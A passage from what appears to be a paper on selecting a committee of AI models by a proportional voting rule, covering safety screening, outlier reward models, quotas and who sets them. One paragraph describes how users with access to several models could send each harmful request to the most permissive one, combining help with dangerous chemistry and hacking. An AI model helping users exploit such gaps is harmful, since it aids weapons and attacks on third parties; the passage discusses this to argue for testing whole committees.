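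A single policy can do almost as well as a pair for the worst-off user. In the five-user example, a policy that behaves like B half the time and like C the other half gives every user 6.5 on average, while the best pair for the worst-off user guarantees 6.8. But the single policy's total is 32.5, compared with 42 for the pair A and D. In this example, a second model mainly benefits users with strong preferences.

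### Harmful preferences

The Chamberlin-Courant rule counts each user's opinion of their favourite committee member and ignores their opinion of the rest. A model that one user loves is therefore not penalised if the other 99 consider it dangerous. In the example with 98 like-minded users, c wins a place with a single supporter, even if that supporter likes it because it helps people make weapons. Justified representation doesn't prevent this and can even require it, because a committee of ten must include such a model if a tenth of users approve of nothing else. The people the model could harm may not be users, and those who are may be satisfied with their own chatbot.

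The developer therefore has to remove unacceptable models before applying the rule. In the five-user example, D will help with anything. If it fails a safety screen, the best pair becomes A and C, the score falls from 42 to 39.6, and the two users who wanted D get C. If preferences were single-crossing before screening, the line algorithm still works on the smaller pool.

Screening reward models by popularity is a poor substitute for testing what models do. Halpern and colleagues propose removing reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, and prove that this need not damage calibration much. But their definition of an outlier is very lenient. Suppose majorities average 76%, so that even the best reward model disagrees with 24% of judgments, and the calibration error is 0.01. The lowest disagreement threshold their theorem covers is then 78%. A reward model that opposed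 every majority would disagree with only 76% of judgments, so no reward model would count as an outlier.

A stricter threshold would still measure how unusual a reward model is rather than how harmful it is. It could remove a harmless minority taste, while a reward model that shares everyone's tastes except on rare questions about weapons would look almost normal.

The developer also needs to test the committee as a whole, because users who can switch between models can take each request to the most permissive one. One model might refuse dangerous chemistry questions but help with hacking, while another does the reverse. Each could stay within a limit on its overall rate of harmful answers, yet a user with access to both could get help with chemistry and hacking.

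Some topics may need the same treatment from every model. Halpern and colleagues suggest that models answer neutrally or refuse to answer when an issue is highly contested or sensitive. They also warn that too many refusals make a system less useful, and that apparently neutral answers can contain hidden bias.

### Quotas and who sets them

A developer may also want to restrict which combinations of models are allowed. It might require at least two models that run on a phone, one that works well in each major language, or a thoroughly tested default. Each such quota adds one linear constraint to an integer program. The line algorithm can handle a quota by recording how many models of the required type it has chosen so far. A quota of two makes its tables three times as large, since the count can be zero, one, or at least two. The algorithm must also be able to choose a model that serves nobody,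 in case the quota requires one.

Quotas can lower total satisfaction. In the five-user example, requiring B as the default lowers it by 1.8 points. Reserved places also weaken the protection for groups, because the swap argument then applies only to the remaining places. If two of ten places go to fixed models, the guarantee covers groups of at least an eighth of the users instead of a tenth.

The rule takes the pool, the number of places and the quotas as given, so whoever sets them can change the result without changing any ballots. Safety screening protects people who have no vote, so users shouldn't be able to waive it, even by a large majority. The developer therefore decides which models are unsafe, ideally with a check by a regulator or an independent assessor, since a developer could label a model unsafe because it is expensive or embarrassing. Quotas mostly affect the users themselves,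 so users have a stronger claim to help set them.

In both cases, the outcome is harder to manipulate if the criteria are public and fixed before anyone knows which committee would benefit. The developer could also publish how much each restriction lowers satisfaction, which only requires running the selection again without that restriction.
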